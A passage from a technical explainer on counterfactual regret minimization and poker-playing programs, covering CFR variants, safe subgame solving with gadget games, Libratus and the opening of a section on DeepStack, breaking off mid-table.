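$$\sum_{I} p'_i(I) \sum_{a} \pi'(a \mid I)\, R^T(I, a),$$

where *p*′ᵢ(*I*) is the probability that π′ plays to reach *I*. Neither set of probabilities can exceed 1, so the gain is at most the sum, over all information sets, of the largest positive regret at each. Zinkevich and colleagues proved this and combined it with the limit for regret matching to get

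$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta_i\, |\mathcal{I}_i|\, \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where |*I*ᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets and |*A*ᵢ| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to +2 and each player has six information sets with two actions each, so the bound on each player's average regret is about 34/√*T*. Guaranteeing an average regret below a hundredth of a chip would take 11.5 million iterations. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues proved a tighter bound in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. It depends on how the information sets follow one another, and lowers the figure to 3.8 million for the first player and 1.9 million for the second. Actual runs usually converge much faster than either bound guarantees, so researchers choose between variants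 mainly by measuring exploitability.

### Sampling

A full iteration visits every history, which takes too long in a large game. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore dealt one random set of cards per iteration and updated only the information sets that were possible with those cards. They used an abstraction of limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands as identical. Each iteration visited 18,496 of the abstraction's 1.65 × 10¹² states. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet an opponent playing within the abstraction could win less than 13 mbb/game against its policy. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the figure was 2.2 mbb/game.

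Lanctot and colleagues generalised this into Monte Carlo CFR. The program samples some of the ways a hand can end and divides each sampled payoff by the probability of having sampled it. The resulting values are noisy but correct on average. They analysed two sampling schemes in detail:

- External sampling draws chance events and the opponent's actions at random but tries all of the updating player's own actions.
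- Outcome sampling plays out a single hand and updates only the decisions along it.

External sampling removes beliefs even from the arithmetic. In the earlier example of a queen facing a bet under uniform play, the first player bets with a jack in one sample in twelve, and the program records +2 for calling. The first player bets with a king in another one in twelve, and the program records −2 for calling. It records −1 for folding in both cases. Averaged over all samples, calling is worth 0 and folding −1/6. These match the earlier counterfactual values because likelier hands are sampled more often.

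For any fixed level of confidence, external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR. If the players make about equally many decisions, the work per iteration is roughly the square root of that in full CFR. In one-card poker with a 500-card deck, a full iteration took 28 seconds and an externally sampled one took 99 microseconds. Outcome sampling was faster, at 46 microseconds, but its bound is worse because dividing by very small probabilities produces very noisy values. Schmid, who helped develop a variant that reduces this noise, writes that sampling methods usually converge more slowly than methods that traverse the whole tree.

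### CFR+

Oskari Tammelin, whom Schmid describes as a hobbyist, found a version that is often at least ten times faster than plain CFR. CFR+ makes three changes:

- It resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration.
- The players update in turn instead of simultaneously, so the second responds to the policy that the first has just adopted.
- Iteration *t* has weight *t* in the average policy, so early iterations soon stop mattering.

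The reset helps a policy change faster. In the Kuhn example, folding the queen to a bet has a total regret of −23/48 after three iterations of plain CFR. Suppose that from then on the first player never bluffed and always bet the king. The total would rise by 1/6 per iteration, so the second player would start to fold after three more iterations, or after only one if the total had been reset to zero.

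None of this improves the worst-case guarantee. Brown and Sandholm note that the best known bound for CFR+ is twice that for CFR, and they give a small matrix game in which CFR+ converges slowly. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), Tammelin, Burch and colleagues offered what they called a hint towards an explanation of why CFR+ works so well. They bounded a stricter kind of regret, which compares the player with a benchmark that can switch actions over time. According to Schmid (2021), nobody really knows the reason.

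Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, report that updating the players in turn speeds up the algorithm by one to two orders of magnitude. The speedup depends partly on keeping information about the opponent's new policy in the stored regrets. They compared two methods that receive this information. One adds it permanently to the regrets, as alternation does, while the other uses it to choose the next policy and then discards it. On a family of games with two actions per player, the second method's policies ended up between 5 and 154 times as exploitable as the first's, with a median of 29. A common explanation for the speedup is that seeing the opponent's new policy works like a correct prediction of the opponent's next move, but this result shows that having the information is not enough.

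### Limit hold'em and Cepheus

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had used CFR+ to "essentially" solve the two-player limit game. They used the full game, with no abstraction beyond merging hands that differ only in suit. At four bytes per number, the regrets and the policy would have filled 262 terabytes, so the team rounded and compressed the numbers and split the game into 110,565 parts stored across the disks of a computer cluster.

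The cluster had 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One iteration took about an hour, and the run took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, or 900 core-years. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. The general bound is much too loose to establish such a low exploitability after so few iterations, so the team calculated the best response directly.

"Essentially" refers to an exploitability threshold of 1 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues calculated that, at this threshold, someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind because of luck. They also showed that the dealer, who posts the small blind, wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game when both sides play perfectly. They quote Koller and Pfeffer's earlier remark about solving full-scale poker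 that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so".

Cepheus plays the policy from the final iteration of CFR+, because the team computed the average policy and found it more exploitable. The team had often seen the current policies of CFR+ approach zero exploitability, but Li and Huang's survey of the theory notes that these policies can cycle in other games. A program that plays its last policy therefore needs a separate check of its exploitability, which the Cepheus team was able to make.

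### Discounting and prediction

CFR and CFR+ weight every iteration's regrets equally, so a bad early iteration can affect the strategy for a very long time. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration plays each action with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of about −333,333, which gives the first two actions regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. After that, the second action's regret grows relative to the first's by only about one per iteration. CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to choose the second action with probability 1. Brown and Sandholm's linear CFR, which gives iteration *t* weight *t* in both the regrets and the average strategy, takes 970.

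Their discounted CFR shrinks the stored regrets at every iteration, and shrinks negative ones faster than positive ones:

| Method | Factor for positive regret | Factor for negative regret | Weight of iteration *t* in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+ | 1 | 0 | *t* |
| Linear CFR | *t*/(*t* + 1) | *t*/(*t* + 1) | *t* |
| Discounted CFR | *t*^1.5/(*t*^1.5 + 1) | 1/2 | *t*² |

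In tests on late betting rounds of no-limit hold'em and a five-card version of Goofspiel, discounted CFR usually did two or three times better than CFR+ in poker and about as well in Goofspiel. In small pots with large stacks, where one bad bet can lose forty times the pot, linear CFR did best early in the run but later fell behind CFR+. Linear discounting also improved Monte Carlo CFR, whereas the changes in CFR+ do not. Halving negative regrets keeps the regrets of bad actions from becoming very negative, so the program cannot safely skip those actions for long stretches to save time.

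Predictive methods add a guess about the next iteration's regrets before choosing a policy. They usually guess that these will resemble the last iteration's regrets. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) combined this with CFR+ and beat earlier algorithms by orders of magnitude on games other than poker, while discounted CFR stayed ahead on poker. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that a version of CFR can keep total regret below a constant, so average regret falls as 1/*T* instead of 1/√*T*. It also shows that the best single policy found so far approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√*T*. Both results require a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which play can reach every decision.

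### Automated search and parallel computing

People found all these variants by trying out update rules. Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the search in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). Their system, AlphaEvolve, had a language model rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, sets the next policy and computes the average. It kept the versions with the lowest exploitability on four small games. Starting from CFR+, it arrived at an algorithm called VAD-CFR. They compared VAD-CFR with seven methods designed by people on 18 games, including the four used in the search, and it had the lowest exploitability on 15. One of the seven methods came from *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2024).

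The researchers then removed parts of the evolved code to see which ones mattered. Three did on the games outside the search:

- The program leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average policy. Without this delay, exploitability was typically about a hundred times higher.
- It discounts negative regrets by the factor *t*^−0.1/(*t*^−0.1 + 1).
- It predicts the next regrets, with less and less weight on the prediction as the run goes on.

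WOP-CFR, a simpler algorithm with only these parts, was about six times more exploitable than VAD-CFR on the four games used in the search, but typically about 24% less exploitable on the other games. The removed parts had mostly fitted VAD-CFR to the four search games.

The discount factor starts at 1/2, the value that discounted CFR uses throughout, and is still about 1/3 after 1,000 iterations, although Li and colleagues call the discounting extreme and say that the factor falls rapidly towards zero. The 500-iteration delay is half the length of their 1,000-iteration test runs, so it may not suit longer runs. They have no proof that either algorithm converges, and every test game had fewer than 350,000 information states, far fewer than hold'em has.

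Other recent work makes each iteration faster without changing the result. This matters most for programs that must solve part of a game within seconds during play. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) divides each iteration into seven stages and shares the work between five processor threads and a graphics processor in one desktop machine. The program looks ahead a limited distance in no-limit hold'em and uses a neural network to estimate values beyond that. After the flop, it ran 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than a single thread, taking about 50 milliseconds per iteration on a tree with over a billion histories. Brown and Sandholm say that users typically stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations, which would take about 5 to 50 seconds at that speed. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from compiling the game into a fixed sequence of operations for a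 graphics processor.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof that CFR approaches a Nash equilibrium applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, where players never forget what they have seen and done. With more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, each player's average regret still goes to zero. Brown and Sandholm note that play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of policies from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed policy in advance.

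Such a distribution may depend on coordination that the separate average policies lose. Suppose the two drivers in the crossroads example meet every day and take turns going first. Neither has any regret, because always going would have caused a crash every other day and always stopping would have meant never going first. But each driver's average policy is to go half the time, and if both follow it independently, they crash one day in four. Researchers still run CFR on games with three or more players, and Li and colleagues measured low exploitability in some of these games, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

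Perfect recall matters because the proof uses the player's own probability of reaching an information set. If a player has forgotten an earlier choice, one information set can contain histories that the player reached with different probabilities, and the sum over information sets no longer bounds total regret. Some poker programs use abstractions that discard earlier details to save memory, which Bowling and colleagues call "powerful (but unsound)".

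The guarantee also applies only to the game that the program solves. Zinkevich and colleagues' figure of 2.2 mbb/game applied to opponents who also treated similar hands as identical, but a real opponent can tell them apart. Cepheus avoided this by solving the full limit game. No-limit hold'em is much too large for a table of regrets, so programs for it have to solve an abstraction, replace the table with a neural network, as *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) does, or solve parts of the game as they come up during play.

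## Solving part of a game during play: safe subgame solving and Libratus

The standard approach to no-limit hold'em was to solve an abstraction, a simplified game that merges similar hands or allows fewer bet sizes, and to use its solution to play the full game. A policy computed for the whole game before play is called a blueprint. Subgame solving refines the blueprint during play by computing a more detailed policy for the part of the game that has been reached. This is difficult to do without making the overall policy easier to exploit.

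### Abstraction and rounding

Libratus, which in January 2017 became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, started from an abstraction that cut the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹². In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe two kinds of simplification. A player with $20,000 in chips who bets in whole dollars can have nearly 20,000 actions, and the abstraction keeps only a few of them. It also sorts similar hands into groups and treats all the hands in a group the same way. In the third betting round, it sorts the 55 million possible combinations of private and public cards into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

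Grouping hands loses distinctions that can decide a pot, such as the one between a king-high and a queen-high flush. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how exploitable this makes a strategy in a version of hold'em that ends after the second betting round. That round has 1,286,792 information sets for each sequence of bets. The solution of the abstraction was exploitable in the full game for 284 mbb/game with 200 groups, 165 with 2,000 and 41 with 30,000.

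Leaving out bet sizes causes a different problem, because the opponent may use them anyway. Programs used to round such a bet to a nearby size in the abstraction, which is harmless if the bet is $101 and the nearest size is $100. But suppose the pot is $100 on the last round, the opponent bets $150, and the program rounds this up to $200. It has to call a $200 bet one time in three to make bluffing unprofitable, so it calls the $150 bet equally often. A $150 bluff then wins $100 two times in three and loses $150 one time in three, for an average profit of about $17 with any hand.

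### Why a subgame has no solution of its own

A subgame is the rest of the game from a public state onward, including every hidden history consistent with that state. In poker, the sequence of bets and the face-up cards define the subgame. To solve it, a program needs to know how likely each hidden history is when the subgame begins. The obvious method is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far and calculate these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving because the opponent may have played differently.

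*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies to show what can go wrong. The opponent secretly picks heads or tails, and the player then tries to pick the same side. A match on tails pays double.

| Player picks | Opponent picked heads | Opponent picked tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 2 |

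In the only equilibrium, the player and the opponent each pick heads two thirds of the time, and the player wins 2/3 on average. Suppose the blueprint is this equilibrium and a program solves the player's decision again, assuming that the opponent picked heads with probability 2/3. That belief is correct, but heads and tails both earn 2/3 against it (tails earns 1/3 × 2), so it doesn't determine which policy the player should use. The program might then always pick heads. An opponent who notices can always pick tails, which reduces the player's average from 2/3 to 0.

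Unsafe solving has the same problem in poker. In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) computed an almost exact equilibrium of Leduc hold'em, deleted its policy for the second betting round and solved that round again. Exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand with the unsafe method, however long the program ran, but kept falling towards zero with their own method.

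The right policy in a subgame can also depend on payoffs outside it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game called Coin Toss. One player, called the owner here, sees how a fair coin landed and then either sells it or plays. By selling, the owner gains $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the owner plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

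The guesser should say heads 25% of the time. Playing is then worth $0.50 to the owner with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, and the owner averages zero. If the two sale prices are swapped, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guessing stay the same.

### The gadget game

Burch and colleagues solved both problems by replacing the belief about the opponent's past play with a list of values. Their construction adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame, and later papers call the result a gadget game. The program builds and solves it as follows:

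1. For each hand the opponent might hold, it calculates how much the opponent could earn from this point by playing as well as possible against the blueprint.
2. It deals the hidden cards at random. The probabilities take account of chance and of the program's own earlier actions, but not of the opponent's.
3. The opponent looks at their hand and either enters the subgame or stops and takes the value from step 1 as a fixed payoff.
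4. If the opponent enters, play continues under the ordinary rules.
5. The program solves this game, for example with CFR, keeps its own half of the solution and throws away the opponent's.

The program still uses a range, but only for its own hand. It can calculate that range exactly because it knows its own policy.

The result is safe because the opponent gains nothing from the new policy with any hand. The opponent can always stop, so each hand is worth at least its fixed payoff. The program can always keep playing the blueprint, which limits each hand to at most that payoff. In an equilibrium of the gadget game, each hand is therefore worth exactly its fixed payoff, and entering cannot be worth more. This means an opponent who changes how they play earlier in the game cannot gain either. Burch and colleagues prove that the whole policy is no more exploitable than before. If the blueprint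 and the solution are only approximate, exploitability can rise, but by no more than an amount that shrinks with the two errors.

In the matching-pennies example, the fixed payoff under the equilibrium blueprint is −2/3 whether the opponent picked heads or tails. If the player picks heads less than two thirds of the time, an opponent who picked heads gains by entering the subgame, and if the player picks heads more often than that, an opponent who picked tails gains by entering. The player's only solution to the gadget game is therefore to pick heads exactly two thirds of the time, which is the equilibrium policy that unsafe solving could fail to preserve.

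However, the guarantee is only that the policy gets no worse. Suppose the blueprint picks heads half the time. The fixed payoffs are −1/2 after heads and −1 after tails. Any change to the policy would give the opponent a better payoff in one of the two cases, so the only solution is the blueprint itself, even though picking heads more often would make the policy less exploitable.

According to Schmid, the original purpose of subgame solving was to save memory. CFR-D, an algorithm by Burch and colleagues, runs CFR on the early part of the game. At each iteration it solves every later subgame, keeps the values and discards the policy. During a match, it uses a gadget game to rebuild the policy for whichever subgame comes up. Burch and colleagues calculated that limit hold'em would fit in less than 16 gigabytes this way, while a complete policy takes more than 200 terabytes. But the work grows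 with the fourth power of the accuracy required instead of the square, and they judged that it would take too long.

They also tried using the gadget game to improve a poor blueprint. In Leduc, they started with an abstraction whose players could not always tell which card was face up, and whose solution was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving the second round without the abstraction reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at 0.39. Against the original blueprint, unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more, as expected, since its assumption about the opponent was true in this match.

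### Margins, gifts and estimates

Later methods keep the gadget game but change its objective or its fixed payoffs. In Coin Toss, suppose a poor blueprint has the guesser say heads half the time, say tails a quarter of the time and forfeit a quarter of the time. Forfeiting pays the owner $1, so playing is worth $0 to the owner with heads and $0.50 with tails. The blueprint has the owner play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, so after the owner plays, the belief that the coin shows heads is 60%.

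| Method | Fixed payoff with heads | Fixed payoff with tails | Guesser says heads | Owner's best average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint | | | 50%, forfeiting 25% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | | | always | $0.75 |
| Original gadget game | $0 | $0.50 | at least 50%, with tails at least 25% | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | $0 | $0.50 | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | $0.50 | $0.50 | 50% | $0.25 |
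| Maxmargin with equilibrium values | $0.50 | −$0.50 | 25% | $0 |

The owner averages zero in equilibrium, so the last column is also the guesser's exploitability. Unsafe solving increases this exploitability because a guesser who trusts the 60% always says heads, and the owner responds by selling heads and playing tails. The original gadget game prevents this increase but allows any policy that does no worse than the blueprint, including the blueprint itself with its pointless forfeits.

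Maxmargin goes further by making the smallest margin as large as possible, where the margin for a hand is the amount by which the new policy lowers what the opponent can earn with it. In Coin Toss, saying heads 62.5% of the time lowers the owner's value by $0.25 whichever side the coin lands on.

This still spends effort on a situation that should not arise. An owner with heads who plays for $0 gives up a sale worth $0.50. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. The guesser can let the owner's value for playing with heads rise by up to $0.50 without giving the owner a reason to play rather than sell. Raising the fixed payoff by the size of the gift lets the guesser concentrate on tails.

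Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, use the example of the worst starting hand, a two and a seven of different suits, which a player should fold at once. Earlier methods would still protect against this hand late in the game as carefully as against any other. With gifts, the program takes into account that an opponent who holds it has already made a costly mistake.

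A program has to avoid using the same gift, the value an opponent gave up through an earlier mistake, twice. If a random card can lead to either of two subgames and the program solves whichever one comes up, the extra value it allows the opponent in each counts against the same gift. Brown and Sandholm therefore divide the gift between the subgames. In their tests, each gift had to be divided among 1,755 possible flops, which left very little for each. Leaving the gift undivided usually gave better results but weakened the guarantee.

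A larger improvement came from using different fixed payoffs. The values an opponent can earn against a bad blueprint are too high, so a policy that only has to match them is too cautious. Brown and Sandholm instead use estimates of what each hand would be worth if the program played the subgame as well as possible. These estimates come from the abstraction, which is better at predicting values than at producing a good policy. In one two-round game, perfect play wins 37 mbb/game for the second player. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game estimated this at 35, although its policy for the first player could lose 112.

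With estimates, the new policy can be more exploitable than the blueprint, but only to a limited extent. Let *v*\*(*h*) be what the opponent can earn with hand *h* against the best policy available in the subgame, and suppose every estimate *e*(*h*) is within Δ of it. Playing that best policy would give each hand a margin of *e*(*h*) − *v*\*(*h*), which is at least −Δ. Maxmargin finds a policy whose smallest margin is at least as good. Against that policy, the opponent therefore earns at most

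$$e(h) + \Delta \;\le\; v^*(h) + 2\Delta$$

with any hand. The exploitability of the whole policy is at most 2Δ above the lowest that changes within the subgames could achieve. In Coin Toss, exact estimates give the guesser the equilibrium policy.

### Safe and unsafe solving in three test games

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on cut-down versions of hold'em that were small enough for an exact calculation of exploitability. Each player could use only two bet sizes, and the program solved one subgame, on reaching the last betting round. The results are in mbb/game:

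| Test game | Blueprint alone | With unsafe solving | With safe solving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two rounds, small | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Two rounds, large | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by a factor of more than four in every game. Unsafe solving did even better in the small game and nearly as well in the three-round game, but in the large two-round game it made the policy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. It did not have this problem in the same game with cruder blueprints, where exploitability reached 66 mbb/game with 200 groups of hands and 38 with 2,000. Because the failure came with the most detailed blueprint, a program's designers could not have predicted it from the earlier results.

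The figures for the small game are ten times those in the 2017 paper, which reports 9.13, 0.551 and 2.26 for the same experiment. The lower figures are more plausible, because that paper reports an exploitability of 88.7 for a much cruder blueprint for this game. The comparison between methods is the same in both sets of figures.

"Safe" in this table has a looser meaning than in Burch and colleagues' theorem. The numbers match those for a method in the 2017 paper that combines gifts with estimated values, so its policy can in principle be worse than the blueprint. In the large game, the methods that guarantee no increase in exploitability ended with higher exploitability than this one, at 23.1 mbb/game for the original gadget game and 19.5 for maxmargin. Estimates alone did worse, at 30.1. Treating each fixed payoff as a range of possible values, to allow for errors in the estimates, lowered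 the figure to 10.5, and adding gifts lowered it to 9.84.

### Choosing among the solutions of a gadget game

A gadget game typically has infinitely many equilibria. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, show that these can differ greatly in exploitability once the program uses them in the full game. If the opponent's best choice with a certain hand is to stop, nothing the program does against that hand affects the result of the gadget game. A solver can therefore leave the program with a bad reply, such as the forfeits in Coin Toss. In the real game the opponent cannot stop, and may well reach the subgame with that hand.

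Their remedy is to require the opponent to enter the subgame with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, and to let that fraction shrink towards zero. The program then needs a good reply to every hand. The designer chooses the relative sizes of the fractions, and Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the probability that the blueprint would have brought each hand to this point. This reintroduces the belief that unsafe solving relies on, but only to choose among safe policies.

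How much this refinement helps depends on the blueprint. In Coin Toss, it would stop the guesser from forfeiting. But because the blueprint implies a 60% probability of heads, the guesser would choose heads as often as safety permits, which is 75% of the time. The resulting policy would be as exploitable as the blueprint.

In tests on Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and a five-card version of Goofspiel, the refinement never increased exploitability and sometimes cut it by more than half. The tests used 45 blueprints for each game, 25 from different stages of a CFR run and 20 at random. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved, which fits its failure in the large two-round game. The original gadget game with the refinement did about as well as unsafe solving and kept its guarantee, although CFR needed more iterations to converge.

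In the same experiments, Kubíček and colleagues found that the original gadget game with the refinement beat maxmargin in Leduc, which casts doubt on the common view that maxmargin is the better gadget game. Maxmargin concentrates on the hand with the smallest improvement over the blueprint, and this can exclude every equilibrium of the full game if the blueprint is poor. Obscuro, a dark chess program that solves only part of the usual subgame, computes both gadget games and picks one by a rule of thumb.

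Neither gadget game can always repair a bad blueprint. If the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, an opponent who chose scissors always loses. Any change would help that opponent, so both gadget games return the policy of always playing rock. For subgames too large to list, Kubicek and colleagues use the same construction but replace the table with a trained neural network.

### How Libratus worked

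Libratus had three parts: a blueprint, a subgame solver and a program that improved the blueprint overnight. It used about 25 million processor-core hours, of which 13 million went to experiments and evaluation. The blueprint took about 6 million, and the other two parts about 3 million each.

Libratus computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR on 196 nodes of a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. In the second half of the run, the program usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times as fast. Skipping these actions also improved the policies for merged hands. All the hands in a group share one policy, which is a compromise between what would suit each hand best. Once the program skipped bad actions, situations that would never arise in real play stopped influencing that compromise.

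For the first two betting rounds, the abstraction did not merge any hands and included many bet sizes. Libratus normally played these rounds from the blueprint, rounding the opponent's bets to sizes in the abstraction. From the third round on, it used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth.

Libratus solved the rest of the hand in real time when it reached the third round, or earlier if no further bets were possible, using CFR+ on 50 nodes. It considered every possible hand of cards separately. Each time the opponent bet, Libratus built a new subgame that included the exact size of the bet, solved it and used the solution as the blueprint for what followed. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. The fixed payoff for each hand of cards was the value of the best action the opponent could have taken within the abstraction, so an unusual bet size should not have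 gained the opponent anything.

An experiment tested nested solving in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which was left out of the abstraction. When the program rounded the missing bet to a size in the abstraction, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game, nearly twice what a player loses by folding every hand of hold'em. Nested solving reduced this to 148 mbb/game with the unsafe method and 119 with the safe one.

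Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, on first reaching the third round, and safe solving after that. Brown and Sandholm explain that the unsafe method needs less information from the blueprint and does well in certain situations. Each time it began solving, the program also changed all its own bet sizes by a random percentage, up to 8%, so that its opponents kept facing new sizes.

DeepStack, which another team developed at about the same time, also solves a new subgame in response to each bet, but does so from the start of the hand. *Student of Games* (2021) describes DeepStack's method, continual re-solving, as the counterpart of classical game search for games with hidden information.

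Libratus still rounded bet sizes in the early rounds, and the overnight program addressed this weakness. Each day it picked three first-round bet sizes, based on how often the human players had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the abstraction. The players were searching for weak spots, so their bets helped determine which gaps the program worked on. Three sizes were about as many as the computers could handle in 24 hours. The program calculated a response to each, and if the calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the response to its blueprint.

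### Tests and the match against professionals

Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program from the previous year and the strongest in the 2016 computer poker competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
| --- | --- |
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions in the last two rounds | +18 ± 21 |
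| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | +63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone did not measurably outperform the older program in these tests. Dropping low-probability actions helped a little, but it makes a policy more predictable, which an adaptive opponent could exploit. Most of Libratus's advantage came from solving subgames. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by 12 and 24 mbb/game.

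In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. To give them a reason to play well throughout, the organisers divided $120,000 of the $200,000 prize money according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four.

Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and finished ahead of each player individually. Two years earlier, Claudico had lost to professionals by 91 mbb/game. If the hands were independent, the probability of a result like Libratus's occurring by chance would be about 0.0002. They were not fully independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but such a large margin over so many hands leaves little doubt that Libratus was the stronger side.

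The match does not show how close Libratus was to an equilibrium. The Cepheus team had calculated their program's exploitability in limit hold'em, but no one could do the same for Libratus in the full game, and its four human opponents had only 20 days to look for weaknesses.

### Why Libratus did not model its opponents

Most earlier uses of machine learning in poker tried to find an opponent's mistakes, such as folding too often, and profit from them. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided this because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable itself. For example, a second player in Kuhn poker who always bluffs with the jack does well against someone who folds too much, but against someone who has noticed, loses 2/9 of a chip more per hand than necessary. Some cautious methods of exploitation avoid this risk, but Libratus did not use them.

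Libratus used data about its opponents only to decide which bet sizes to study. The responses it calculated were approximate equilibrium play, so they would have worked against anyone. A partial exception was that, for some of the added bet sizes, the overnight calculation assumed that the opponent would use only that size, which simplifies the problem but is riskier. Libratus relied on those results only against an opponent who used that size most of the time.

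### Automated abstraction

Libratus's designers took most of its bet sizes from earlier programs. Programs also traditionally grouped hands using knowledge of poker, such as a hand's chance of winning against a random hand. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, group hands using a short run of CFR instead. They noticed that CFR ranks hands by value long before it finds a good policy. The ranking after ten iterations had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000.

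The WEVA method first runs a few warm-up iterations on the game without grouping hands and records the value of each hand at every decision point, giving early decisions more weight. It then puts hands with similar records in the same group and solves the smaller game. With 200 groups and ten warm-up iterations, the extra work is about 2.7% of the main calculation.

Li and Huang tested it on the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. With 50 groups and a warm-up of 500 iterations, exploitability was 27% lower than with grouping by chance of winning. With 200 groups it was 24% lower, although a warm-up of only ten iterations made it 7% higher. Part of the gain comes from card removal. On a board with three hearts, a player who holds the ace of hearts but no other heart has a weak hand that is good for bluffing, because the opponent cannot have the best flush. This advantage is reflected in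 the hand's value at later decisions but not in its chance of winning against a random hand.

The advantage was much larger in a variant with two sets of public cards, where no single measure of strength describes a hand. With 200 groups, WEVA's exploitability was 0.00025 of the pot, against 0.00181 for grouping by chance of winning and 0.00058 for a method designed for that variant. CFR can run without grouping in all these games. WEVA's warm-up requires this, so the method suits subgames better than a blueprint for the whole of no-limit hold'em.

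Li, Fang and Huang (2024), in *RL-CFR*, automate the choice of bet sizes instead. This choice matters a great deal. In an earlier result they quote, a program that could bet half the pot, the pot or twice the pot gained 96 mbb/game over one that could bet only the pot or all its chips. Their program always considers folding, calling and betting everything, and a neural network adds up to three more bet sizes for each situation. During training, CFR solves the game once with the network's sizes and once with a standard set, and the network's reward is the difference in expected winnings.

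The network takes only the public state as input, not the ranges, because the ranges at later decisions change with every iteration of CFR, and CFR might not converge if the bet sizes changed with them. Li and colleagues report that the program beat Slumbot, a strong program that anyone can play online, by 84 ± 17 mbb/game over more than 250,000 hands. It also beat their own copy of ReBeL by 64 ± 11 mbb/game over more than 600,000 hands. ReBeL learns by self-play over public belief states and used fixed bet sizes in this test.

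## DeepStack: a value network that takes beliefs as input

DeepStack, developed by researchers in Alberta and Prague, works without a blueprint for the whole of no-limit hold'em, which Libratus needed before it could solve any part of the game during play. At every decision, DeepStack computes a policy for the current situation, uses it to choose one action and then discards it, a method Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving. To finish within seconds, it usually looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand would be worth from there.

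### What DeepStack stores between decisions

DeepStack keeps two lists, each with one number for every private hand. The first is its own range, and the second is the opponent's counterfactual values, or how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. These are the inputs to a gadget game, except that DeepStack takes the fixed payoffs from its own last solution instead of a blueprint.

At the start of a hand, every entry in the range is equal, and the opponent's values come from a solution of the opening that DeepStack computes in advance. Three rules then keep the lists up to date:

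| Event | DeepStack's own range | Opponent's values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack acts | update with Bayes' rule, using the policy it has just computed | replace with the values that the solution gives after this action |
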